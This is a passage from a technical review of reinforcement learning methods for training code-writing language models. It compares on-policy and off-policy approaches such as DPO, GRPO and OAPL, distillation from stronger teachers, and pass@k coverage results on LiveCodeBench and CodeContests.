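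The comparison between DPO and PPO leaves the role of the loss unclear, because sampling, learning rate and tuning also changed. *Afterburner* (2025), which trained models to write more efficient programs, credits online GRPO with deeper skill than DPO on ranked pairs, but those methods also differ in both loss and sampling. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* comes closer to separating the two effects. With fully online sampling, DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. If that holds for competition programming, most of PPO's advantage over DPO came from fresh samples and better settings. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same SFT model with each loss, using equally fresh programs and equal tuning effort.

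## OAPL: training on programs from an older copy of the same model

If much of PPO's advantage over DPO comes from fresh samples, it matters how fresh they have to be. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) used OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy) to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programs from copies of itself that were up to about 400 updates old. On LiveCodeBench, it matched DeepCoder, which had the same starting point but learned from new programs at every step.

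### Why large-scale training is never exactly on-policy

Large training runs use an inference engine to generate programs quickly and a separate trainer to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they give the same token different probabilities because they differ in numerical precision and in the order of their calculations. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found differences of up to 1.0 for a few tokens, which means that one system treated the token as certain and the other as impossible.

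Policy lag adds to this gap. A model that reasons before answering can write tens of thousands of tokens per problem, and a trainer that waits for every answer is idle much of the time. Many systems therefore let the sampler keep generating answers with old weights while the trainer updates the model.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two causes by running the trainer's software with the sampler's old weights. The numerical gap stayed roughly constant during training, while the lag grew with the trainer's updates. Lag can also make itself worse by distorting the next update. Discarding each batch after a single update, as Li, Liu and colleagues did, removes the lag but would not by itself remove the numerical gap.

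### Importance weighting

The usual correction multiplies each program's contribution to the update by

w(y) = π(y|x) / π_s(y|x)

where π is the current policy and π_s is the policy that sampled the program. A program that the current policy would write twice as often as the sampler counts double. Averaged over enough samples, the weighted update equals the on-policy one.

However, a program's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and the variance of this product typically grows exponentially with length (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*). Suppose each token's ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average weight is 1 at any length, but the average squared weight is 1.01ⁿ for n tokens, which is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. Dividing the number of samples by the average squared weight gives the effective sample size,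 which is roughly the number of on-policy samples that would be equally informative. At 1,000 tokens, 21,000 programs would be worth about one on-policy sample, because a few programs with enormous weights would dominate the update.

Practical systems often weight each token separately and cap the weights. This limits variance but leaves a bias, because a token's weight does not correct for the text before it, which also came from the sampler. Li, Zhou and Lan tested this approach on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 8.2% to 46.5% in 40 updates on fresh samples. When the sampler kept its initial parameters throughout, the model ended at 0.2% without a correction and at 20.9% with capped importance weights. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, weighted training began to depart from on-policy training at update 11, when the effective sample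 size fell below half the actual sample size.

Forty updates were enough to cause serious trouble here, while Ritter and colleagues trained successfully with a lag ten times as long. The number of updates is a poor guide to how much two copies differ unless the updates are similar in size.

### Deriving the OAPL loss

OAPL uses the sampler's programs without reweighting them and chooses an objective that suits them. For each problem x, it looks for the policy that maximises

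E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_s)

where the average is over programs y from π, the reward r is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. DPO has a similar penalty, but usually measures it from the model at the start of training. The best policy has a closed form:

π\*(y|x) = π_s(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the sampler's programs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and writing V\*(x) for β log Z(x) gives

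β log [ π\*(y|x) / π_s(y|x) ] = r(x, y) − V\*(x)

The right-hand side is the program's optimal advantage. V\* is unknown, but a group of G programs from the sampler provides an estimate:

V̂(x) = β log [ (1/G) Σᵢ exp( r(x, yᵢ)/β ) ]

OAPL then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with V̂ in place of V\*:

L_OAPL = Σᵢ ( β log [ π(yᵢ|x) / π_s(yᵢ|x) ] − [ r(x, yᵢ) − V̂(x) ] )²

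The inference engine supplies π_s(y|x) directly, so the loss takes account of both the lag and the numerical gap.

If V̂ is exact, the policy that minimises this loss does not depend on which policy sampled the programs. The equation holds for each program separately, so every squared term is zero at π\*, and sampling some programs more often only changes the weight on terms that are already zero. An ordinary policy gradient without the penalty lacks this property because individual programs still have non-zero advantages at its optimum. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of policy-gradient updates, only importance weighting over whole programs or a penalty like this one combined with the right baseline can preserve the optimum when another policy supplies the data.

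Like DPO, OAPL needs the sampler to produce passing programs. If every program in a group fails, V̂ and every advantage are zero, so the loss only keeps the policy where it is. Cao and colleagues' main performance guarantee, for a closely related method, requires data that cover every candidate policy. They show that a more cautious baseline can reduce this requirement to covering one good policy.

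DPO is derived from the same equation. Subtracting the equation for a failing program from the one for a passing program cancels V\* and leaves a condition on the difference between their log-ratios. OAPL keeps V\*, so each program has its own target.

### One group of eight programs

Suppose that two of eight programs pass and β is 1. The estimated value is

V̂ = log [ (2e + 6) / 8 ] ≈ 0.36

The advantage is about 0.64 for a passing program and −0.36 for a failing one. The target therefore multiplies the probability of a passing program by e^0.64, or about 1.9, and that of a failing one by e^−0.36, or about 0.7. If the sampler's true success rate is 25%, a policy that reaches this target will succeed 48% of the time. Copying the new weights to the sampler and repeating the process would raise the target's success rate to 71%.

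In their experiments, Ritter and colleagues did not use a single β as in this example, but set it to 1 when estimating V̂ and to 0.001 in the loss. For the same eight programs, the equation would then require each passing program's log-ratio to be about 643. No policy can achieve this for all passing programs, because together they already have a quarter of the probability and so can become at most four times as likely. The pull towards the sampler is also very weak, since a log-ratio of −100 changes the bracket in the loss by only 0.1. In practice, the update is close to an ordinary policy gradient on old programs with no importance weights, and the argument about the minimiser does not strictly apply.

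*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why separate values of β help. Even with a single β, estimating V\* from a small group shifts the minimiser towards a policy that favours high-reward programs too aggressively. A larger β in the value estimate counteracts this by bringing V̂ closer to the group's average reward. With β = 0.001 in both places, V̂ in the example would be 0.9986, so passing programs would have almost no advantage and nearly all of the update would go into making failing programs less likely.

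Sakhi and colleagues tested the single-β version on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. In runs with lags of 32 to 256 updates, training became unstable when β was small or the samples were old. Replacing V̂ with the average reward minus β made training more stable. They did not test the two-β version that Ritter and colleagues had used for code.

### The comparison with DeepCoder

DeepCoder and the OAPL model both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Agentica and Together AI trained DeepCoder on about 24,000 problems with a modified GRPO. In their 2025 announcement of the model, Luo, Tan and colleagues reported that training took two and a half weeks on 32 H100 processors.

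Ritter and colleagues used the same problems but sampled responses in only two rounds. The starting model wrote eight responses to each problem. They discarded problems with no correct response and trained the model on the rest for one pass, with the lag setting at 418 updates. The resulting model wrote new responses to 4,000 randomly chosen problems, and they trained it on those for four passes. The two rounds used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Counting each of DeepCoder's shorter early responses as half a response reduces its total to about 580,000, which is still nearly three times as many.

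Stored samples can save even more computation when researchers train several models. *KARL* (2026), which used OAPL to train agents that search for information, reused one large batch for many updates and across separate runs with different settings.

Discarding unsolved problems may have removed a large share of the data. At 256 responses per update, 418 updates cover about 107,000 responses. With eight responses per problem, that is roughly 13,400 of the 24,000 problems.

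For the test, Ritter and colleagues sampled 20 programs for each of 279 LiveCodeBench problems. The OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every k they plotted, and both beat the starting model. Twenty samples only allow estimates up to pass@20. Their results up to pass@256 come from competition mathematics, where OAPL with a lag of 50 updates did better on average than GRPO with importance weights and a lag of at most one. (Whether reinforcement learning generally improves pass@k at large k is disputed.)

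The tie on LiveCodeBench is with the DeepCoder score that Ritter and colleagues measured, which was lower than the published one. Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, the model's documentation, gives 60.6% for DeepCoder and 53.0% for the starting model, a difference of about 21 problems. Ritter and colleagues tried to match the sampling settings and software but could not reproduce the 60.6%, and they link to a public report of others having the same difficulty.

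So the experiment supports a tie under one set of test conditions, but not the claim that OAPL reaches 60.6%. Some unknown difference in the set-up may lower every model's score equally, which would keep the comparison fair, but if it lowers DeepCoder's score more, OAPL looks better than it should. If the starting model scored near its published 53.0% in this set-up, that would suggest a problem specific to DeepCoder. Test settings can make this much difference. With responses limited to 16,000 tokens instead of 64,000, Agentica reports 45.6% for DeepCoder, below the starting model's 50.2%.

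Ritter and colleagues also reported results for the best of four checkpoints, which they selected using the benchmark itself. If all four were equally good, random variation in the sampled programs would add at most about 0.7 points to the best score. Luo and colleagues also used their best checkpoint for the final test, so selecting the best checkpoint probably gave OAPL little advantage.

The two models differ in loss, number of samples and problem selection, as well as in lag. The result is good evidence that a code model can improve without constant fresh sampling, but it does not show that old samples are as good as new ones. Testing that would require OAPL runs that differ only in how often the sampler receives new weights.

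### How often DPO needs fresh samples

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta, reports that kind of experiment for DPO. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it only on its own answers. Depending on the run, they copied the trainer's latest weights to the sampler after every update, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never.

The two tasks were mathematics, where software checked each answer against a known solution, and open-ended chat, where a reward model scored the answers. The experiments included no training on code. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judged. All figures are percentages.

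| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | Not run | Not run | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

On NuminaMath, offline DPO gained 2.5 points and online DPO gained 5.7. DPO with the sampler refreshed every 100 training updates gained 5.4, and its difference from online DPO is within the standard error of about half a point. Some resampling therefore mattered a great deal, but a delay of up to 100 updates made almost no difference. All the samples came from versions of the same model, so the gap between offline and online DPO cannot be due to samples coming from a different model.

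On the chat task, however, training with a 100-update interval was too unstable at the settings used. Programming is closer to the mathematics task because its labels also mark answers as right or wrong, but the same interval may not work for code. The reference model may need updating too. In the mathematics runs, keeping it fixed increased the risk that answers would become extremely short and less accurate. OAPL avoids a fixed reference by measuring its penalty from the sampler, whose weights are updated during training.

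### An old copy is closer than another model

In OAPL, the older copy of the model both writes the programs and serves as the reference for the penalty. If Qwen replaced the older copy in both roles, the target would be Qwen's distribution with passing programs made more likely, so the policy would learn to imitate Qwen.

If Qwen supplied the programs instead, but the old copy still set the penalty, the target probability for a passing program would be a multiple of the tiny probability that the old copy gave it. In the earlier five-program example, with β at 1, the target raises the probability of the policy's own correct program, A, from 0.10 to 0.23, but raises that of the other model's correct program, D, only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

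Training on programs from a more distant source, such as people, can make a model's performance collapse. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika et al., 2026) trained six code models on 8,321 human submissions to programming problems, using a policy gradient with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most improved at first. The smallest, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, gained 48% in relative terms on MBPP. At the same learning rate, its score peaked after four passes over the data and fell to zero by the seventh. Models from the other families collapsed in similar ways.

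The source of the programs was probably not the only cause of the collapses, because Anand and colleagues trained for ten passes and the collapses came at higher learning rates. Low rates kept training stable but generally produced no improvement. But people wrote those programs independently of the model, whereas a copy from 400 updates earlier has the same pretraining and most of the same tendencies. The policy could plausibly still write many of that copy's programs itself, so OAPL's success with them gives little reason to expect success with programs from a different model.

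## AceReason-Nemotron: learning first from a stronger model, then from its own attempts

DeepCoder and the OAPL model both started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA took that same model and a 7-billion-parameter one made in the same way, and trained each further on its own answers. Afterwards, the 7B model solved 53 recent competition problems that its starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. On-policy training should help least with such problems, because the policy almost never writes a program worth learning from.

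### The starting models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company DeepSeek made the two starting models. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem from a checkpoint of R1 and kept only the correct ones. Adding general questions brought the total to about 805,000 examples, of which 211,000 involved code. DeepSeek then used SFT to train six smaller models, including these two, on the examples for two or three passes.

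This was off-policy training for the smaller models. But R1 had learned to reason largely through GRPO on its own responses, so the programs that the smaller models imitated were a product of on-policy training.

### Mathematics first, then code

Chen, Yang and colleagues used GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each batch, they sampled 8 or 16 responses from the policy to each of 128 problems, made one update, and discarded the responses. In early experiments with two or four updates per batch, the policy's outputs lost most of their variety within about 100 steps.

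Training began with mathematics, partly because checking code is slow. Running the tests for 1,024 programs took about 552 seconds, while checking 1,024 mathematical answers took about 4 seconds. The policy trained on about 49,000 mathematics problems while the limit on response length rose from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. It then trained on code with limits of 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and finished with another round of mathematics.

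A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test within the time limit and 0 otherwise. The first code stage left out the hardest problems. The second used the full set, but after each pass it dropped problems that the latest checkpoint solved easily. It also raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and the number of programs per problem from 8 to 16, so that the policy would try more approaches.

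Chen, Yang and colleagues took the code problems from competition websites and removed those with several valid answers, because comparing a program's output with a single stored answer would reject correct programs. They also removed problems with wrong tests, weak tests or no known correct solution, and any problem released after 1 August 2024, when the test period begins. To check whether this filtering mattered, they put some faulty problems back. Tests that rejected correct programs stalled progress early, and tests that accepted wrong ones made the score drop suddenly partway through training.

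Chen, Yang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to filter the problems. It attempted each one eight times, and they rated difficulty by its number of failures and discarded the problems it never solved, which left 8,520. The policy wrote all the programs it trained on in this stage, but the researchers had used a stronger model's results to select problems that were hard but solvable.

The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench as percentages, averaged over eight programs per problem. Here v5 means problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and v6 those from February to May 2025.

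| Model | Training so far | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Distillation from R1 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| | + reinforcement learning on mathematics | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| | + reinforcement learning on code | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B | Distillation from R1 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| | + reinforcement learning on mathematics | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| | + reinforcement learning on code | 61.1 | 54.9 |

Between about a third and two-thirds of each gain came from the mathematics stages, before the policy had trained on any test results. Only the rest can be due to execution feedback. The mathematics stages were also on-policy, so they are still evidence for learning from the model's own attempts, but they show that much of the improvement was in general reasoning.

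### What "never solved in 64 attempts" means

The 7B model gained 30 problems on v5 and 23 on v6 that the distilled model had failed in all 64 attempts. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe such problems as previously unsolvable. But a model can fail 64 times on a problem that it is able to solve. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True success rate | Missed in 64 attempts | Missed in 128 | Missed in 1,024 |
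|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 88% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 53% | 28% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.1% | practically never |

So 64 failures are good evidence that the success rate is below about 5%, but they don't show whether it is 0.5% or zero. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems that the distilled model solves 0.5% of the time, and training raises this to 5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled model would fail to solve about 36 of them, and the trained model would solve about 35 of those 36. These 35 would look like new abilities, though the distilled model could have solved them with more attempts.

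Chance alone can also produce apparent gains. If the same untrained model made two separate sets of 64 attempts at those 50 problems, the second set would solve about 10 problems that the first missed and miss about 10 that the first solved. A count of gains therefore means little without a count of losses, and Chen, Yang and colleagues report only the gains.

Their pass@k results help fill this gap, because the difference in coverage between two models equals the problems gained minus the problems lost. For the 7B model on v6, they sampled 1,024 programs per problem before and after training. For smaller k, they averaged over 100 random draws of k programs from the 1,024. The trained model was about 10 points ahead at every k from 1 to 1,024.

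LiveCodeBench's sixth release added 175 problems. If the v6 test used all of them, a lead of 10 points at 64 attempts is 17 or 18 problems, so a gain of 23 problems implies a loss of about 5. If the test used fewer, the lead is fewer problems and the implied loss is larger. This rough estimate suggests that after training the model failed some problems it had solved before, but solved considerably more new ones.

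The lead at 1,024 attempts is also better evidence of new ability than the count at 64. By then, the distilled model would have solved nearly every problem with a success rate of 0.5%. The trained model must therefore have solved a fair number of problems on which the distilled model's rate was much lower, perhaps below 0.1%. That need not mean zero, but a program that turns up once in several thousand attempts is of little practical use. (Other studies have found that reinforcement learning leaves coverage unchanged or reduces it.)

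### How training could reach harder problems

None of the newly solved problems was in the training set, so the policy cannot have learned from its own rare successes on them and must have learned something from other problems that carried over. If a solution needs five correct steps and the policy gets each right 30% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 400 tries. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 60%, the success rate becomes 7.8%, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 14% to over 99%. Small improvements in common skills can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on problems that need many steps.

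Response length may account for some of the gains too. The tests allowed at most 32,768 tokens per response, including the reasoning, and a response cut off at the limit fails. The first stage of training, with its limit of 8,000 tokens, taught the policy to reason more concisely. If the distilled model often reached the test limit on hard problems, part of the improvement after further training came from finishing within it. Testing the distilled model with a higher limit would help check this.

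Reinforcement learning has more trouble with hard problems in the training set. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), at Tencent, distilled an updated version of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and then trained it with GRPO. With eight programs per problem, the model improved fastest on problems with middling success rates and barely improved on those with the lowest. In one run on only four problems, the success rates on two rose from 16% and 22% to about 80% within 60 steps, while another stayed at 12.5%. About one program in eight passed on that problem, so a complete lack of passing programs cannot explain why the model didn't improve on it.

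Zhu and colleagues had more success with a second stage that used only the hardest problems and sampled at least 64 programs for each, which made it more likely that some would pass. On 33 new problems from the Codeforces website, pass@1 was 11.5% after distillation, 11.2% after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 18.2% after the second. The total gain is equivalent to solving about two more problems. The distilled model could already solve eight of the 33 given ten attempts at each, so the gain may have come entirely from problems it could already solve.

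### A better-taught starting model

The original AceReason experiment leaves open whether more of R1's programs would have helped just as much. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model DeepSeek had used, on far more of R1's responses, about 1.2 million for mathematics and 1.0 million for code. They then applied the earlier reinforcement learning recipe using the same problems.

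| 7B model | v5 after distillation | v5 after reinforcement learning | v6 after distillation | v6 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 37.6 | 51.8 | 34.1 | 44.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' distilled model | 48.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 52.1 |

More and better data from the teacher, R1, raised the starting score by 11.2 points on v5 and 9.7 on v6. The full course of reinforcement learning had raised the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by 14.2 and 10.0 points, so the two gains were almost equal on v6, which has the newer problems.

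Reinforcement learning also added to the gains from the initial training, improving the stronger starting model by a further 8.4 points on v5 and 8.3 on v6. It narrowed the gap between the two models from 11.2 points to 5.4 on v5, but only from 9.7 to 8.0 on v6, so it did not fully make up for weaker initial training.

Liu and colleagues also looked for problems that their distilled model had never solved, this time in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more than ten of these on each of v5 and v6. Its lead in coverage on v6 fell from 8.3 points at one attempt to about 5 at 128, whereas with the weaker starting model the lead had stayed near 10 points up to 1,024 attempts. More distillation may therefore have taught the model to solve some of the problems that reinforcement learning would otherwise have added. The count again leaves out any problems that the model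 stopped solving after reinforcement learning. It could also include some that the distilled model was able to solve, since a problem with a 0.5% success rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

Results from other distilled models also support learning from a stronger model. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned to code from one by SFT alone, scored 51.3% on v5 and 46.1% on v6. The first AceReason 7B model scored half a point higher on v5 and two points lower on v6. At 14 billion parameters, AceReason led the equivalent distilled model by 1.7 points on v5 and 0.8 on v6. Chen, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning has a higher ceiling than distillation, but such small leads between models with different training data are weak support for that general claim.

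### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

DeepSeek compared the two approaches more directly. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning alone, sampling 16 responses per question, and trained another model of the same size only on R1's outputs. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the one trained on R1's outputs scored 57.2%.

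The 17-point difference is large, and it fits the idea that a policy should imitate outside solutions until it succeeds often enough to learn from its own. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 147,000 hours of processor time for R1's training, including 101,000 for an earlier model that learned by reinforcement learning alone and supplied some of R1's first training data. Distillation takes little compute only when a strong teacher already exists, and DeepSeek trained R1 largely with on-policy data.

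Later work at NVIDIA gave the teacher an even larger role. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two models on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including its reasoning. The smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. They trained it for three passes over 1.2 million solutions and then with GRPO. The larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. They trained it for one pass over about 478,000 solutions, without reinforcement learning at this stage.

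The table gives results with one program per problem. Results on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) are shares of the available points. Results on the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university contest, and on the LiveCodeBench Pro collection are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Training so far | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Starting model | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
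| | + SFT | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| | + reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra | Starting model | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| | + SFT | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |

SFT accounted for between 89% and 98% of Nano's improvement. Reinforcement learning added 3.7 points on the ICPC problems, which is less than half a problem because the contest had only twelve.

Ultra-CC beat Nano-CC on all three tests without the final stage, but this is weak evidence about the value of reinforcement learning. Ultra is 18 times larger, before SFT it was already about as good as the finished Nano-CC, and its starting checkpoint had already been trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Ficek and colleagues did not try more on Ultra because they lacked the computing power.

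A stronger teacher improved Ultra more than reinforcement learning improved Nano. Ultra-CC scored 59.4% on IOI 2025 when trained on solutions from GLM-5.2, compared with 50.7% when trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores lower than GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. In PLUM, where the questions were easy and the programs came without long reasoning, stronger source models had been no better than weak ones. A version of Ultra-CC trained on GLM-5.2's solutions later scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, using up to 50 submissions per problem. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

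Nano's reinforcement learning was very short, however, at 39 steps of 1,024 programs each, or about 40,000 programs. The first mathematics stage of AceReason training alone ran for more than a thousand steps. Ficek and colleagues also tried 30 steps of reinforcement learning from earlier points in Nano's training. Without any SFT, the IOI score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9%. When reinforcement learning followed two passes of SFT, the score reached 47.1%, slightly above the 46.7% from a third pass with no reinforcement learning. By that stage, the teacher's data had little left to add, and Nano gained at least as much from about 31,000 of its own programs as from another pass over 1.2 million of the teacher's solutions.

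### The missing control

That last comparison is between scores, without holding computation equal. Generating a response of up to 255,000 tokens takes far more computation than training on one that already exists, and Ficek and colleagues do not report how much each route used. Neither AceReason paper includes an equal-compute comparison. Their reinforcement learning changes which model writes the programs, but it also adds computation, new problems and failing programs, so the gains cannot be credited to on-policy data alone.

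A proper control would start with two copies of the same distilled model and give each the same total computation. One would train on its own programs with GRPO, and the other would continue to train on the teacher's programs for the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 had already attempted each of the 8,520 AceReason problems eight times and solved each at least once, so the second copy would have had a passing program for every problem.

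Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome of such a test would depend on whether the teacher's programs were reused or new. Their distilled model stopped improving after five or six passes over the same data, which suggests that repeating the teacher's programs would not have matched reinforcement learning. But their last expansion of the dataset, which nearly doubled the number of responses per problem, still raised the scores, so continuing to add new programs from the teacher might have matched reinforcement learning. The control should use new samples from R1 as well as the stored ones, and count the compute needed to generate them, which is higher per token because R1 is much larger than its students.

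A third copy could train with a loss that uses both the teacher's passing programs and its failing ones. If it did as well as the GRPO copy, having failing programs to learn from would matter more than which model wrote them. Sampling 1,024 programs per problem from each of the three copies, and counting the problems each stops solving as well as those it starts solving, would show whether training on its own attempts lets a model solve problems that further training on the teacher's programs does not.

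## Drawing up to 1,024 programs per problem: what training gains and loses

After on-policy training, the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model still solved more problems than its starting model when both had 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that reinforcement learning raises pass@1, but that the original model solves more problems than the trained one when both get enough attempts. They conclude that the training makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already find but teaches it nothing fundamentally new.

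### The starting model catches up

Yue and colleagues' main experiment on code used Coder-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M that other researchers had trained with GRPO for 832 steps. They had trained it on 12,000 programming problems from LeetCode and TACO, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. Training raised pass@1 on 880 LiveCodeBench problems from 23.8% to 28.1%. With 128 programs per problem, however, the starting model solved about 50% of the problems and Coder-R1 only 42.8%, a difference of roughly 60 problems. The starting model's curve was still climbing steeply while Coder-R1's had begun to level off, so the gap would probably have grown with more samples.

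Yue and colleagues also list which of 51 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems each model could solve. The starting model solved 23 and Coder-R1 solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model lost four and gained one. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, there should be no gains, but a single gain could easily be luck.

The latest version of the paper adds DeepCoder, the 14-billion-parameter model from the OAPL comparison, and reports that starting models overtook trained ones on every benchmark tested. Ritter and colleagues had found that DeepCoder beat its starting model at every k up to 20. Both results can be right if the starting model overtakes DeepCoder only at some k above 20. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which proposes a different training method, likewise found that ordinary GRPO improved pass@1 on code and mathematics but did not beat the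 starting model at large k.

Yue and colleagues measured perplexity to support the stronger claim that the starting model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. On two competition mathematics problems, the trained model's answers had as low a perplexity under the starting model as the starting model's own more typical answers.

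Perplexity is a poor test of this claim because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one choice that the starting model makes once in 1,000 tries, such as sorting a list. That choice raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 0.7% compared with a choice the model always makes. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity under the starting model even if the model would hardly ever take that approach.

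How long training lasts seems to matter more than which reinforcement learning algorithm is used. On 821 held-out mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues got the following results from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Models trained with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, had pass@256 scores between 67.0 and 69.7.

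### Gains and losses on CodeContests

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that coverage can rise or fall, even for the same starting model and benchmark. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. They then drew 1,024 programs from each model for each of 377 CodeContests questions. The table gives pass@k as percentages.

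| k | Starting model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| 16 | 42.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| 64 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| 256 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 56.1 |
| 1,024 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |

Training on code helped a great deal when few programs were drawn per problem. With one program per problem, the model trained on both mathematics and code solved nearly as many problems as the starting model did with four. That advantage had almost disappeared by 64 programs, and by 256 the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model. The model trained only on mathematics gained less at first but never fell behind the starting model.

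With 1,024 programs per question, the starting model solved 238 questions, the mathematics model 240 and the model trained on both 228. This last model solved 12 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 22 that the starting model had solved. That difference may be a real loss of coverage or just chance. The 12 new questions could have added at most 3.2 points to pass@1, which rose by 11.9 points, so most of the improvement came from solving the same questions more reliably.

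One of the 22 lost questions asks for the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Computing every difference separately takes too long, because a full-length list has about 5 billion pairs. Sorting the numbers first is much faster, because the program can then multiply each number by a weight that depends only on its position and add up the results. For the sorted list 1, 4, 6, the weights are −2, 0 and 2, and the sum is −2 + 0 + 12 = 10, the same as 3 + 5 + 2. The starting model solved this question with 375 of its 1,024 programs, including one that sorted the numbers. After the model was trained on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of its programs ran out of time.

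This loss cannot be due to chance, since the starting model had succeeded more than a third of the time. The reward may have contributed. Cheng and colleagues rewarded each program in training with the fraction of ten tests it passed, so a slow program could still earn most of the reward if only a few tests used large inputs. They don't report how often this happened.

In the opposite case, the problem is to find, for each lamp in a row, the smallest number of switching operations that turns on that lamp and all those before it. Each operation flips a given subset of the lamps. The starting model failed all 1,024 times, while the model trained on both subjects succeeded 74 times (7.2%). Cheng and colleagues calculate that a model with no successes in 1,024 attempts has a true success rate below about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Training therefore probably made success at least 25 times as likely.

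### Amplifying some strategies and suppressing others

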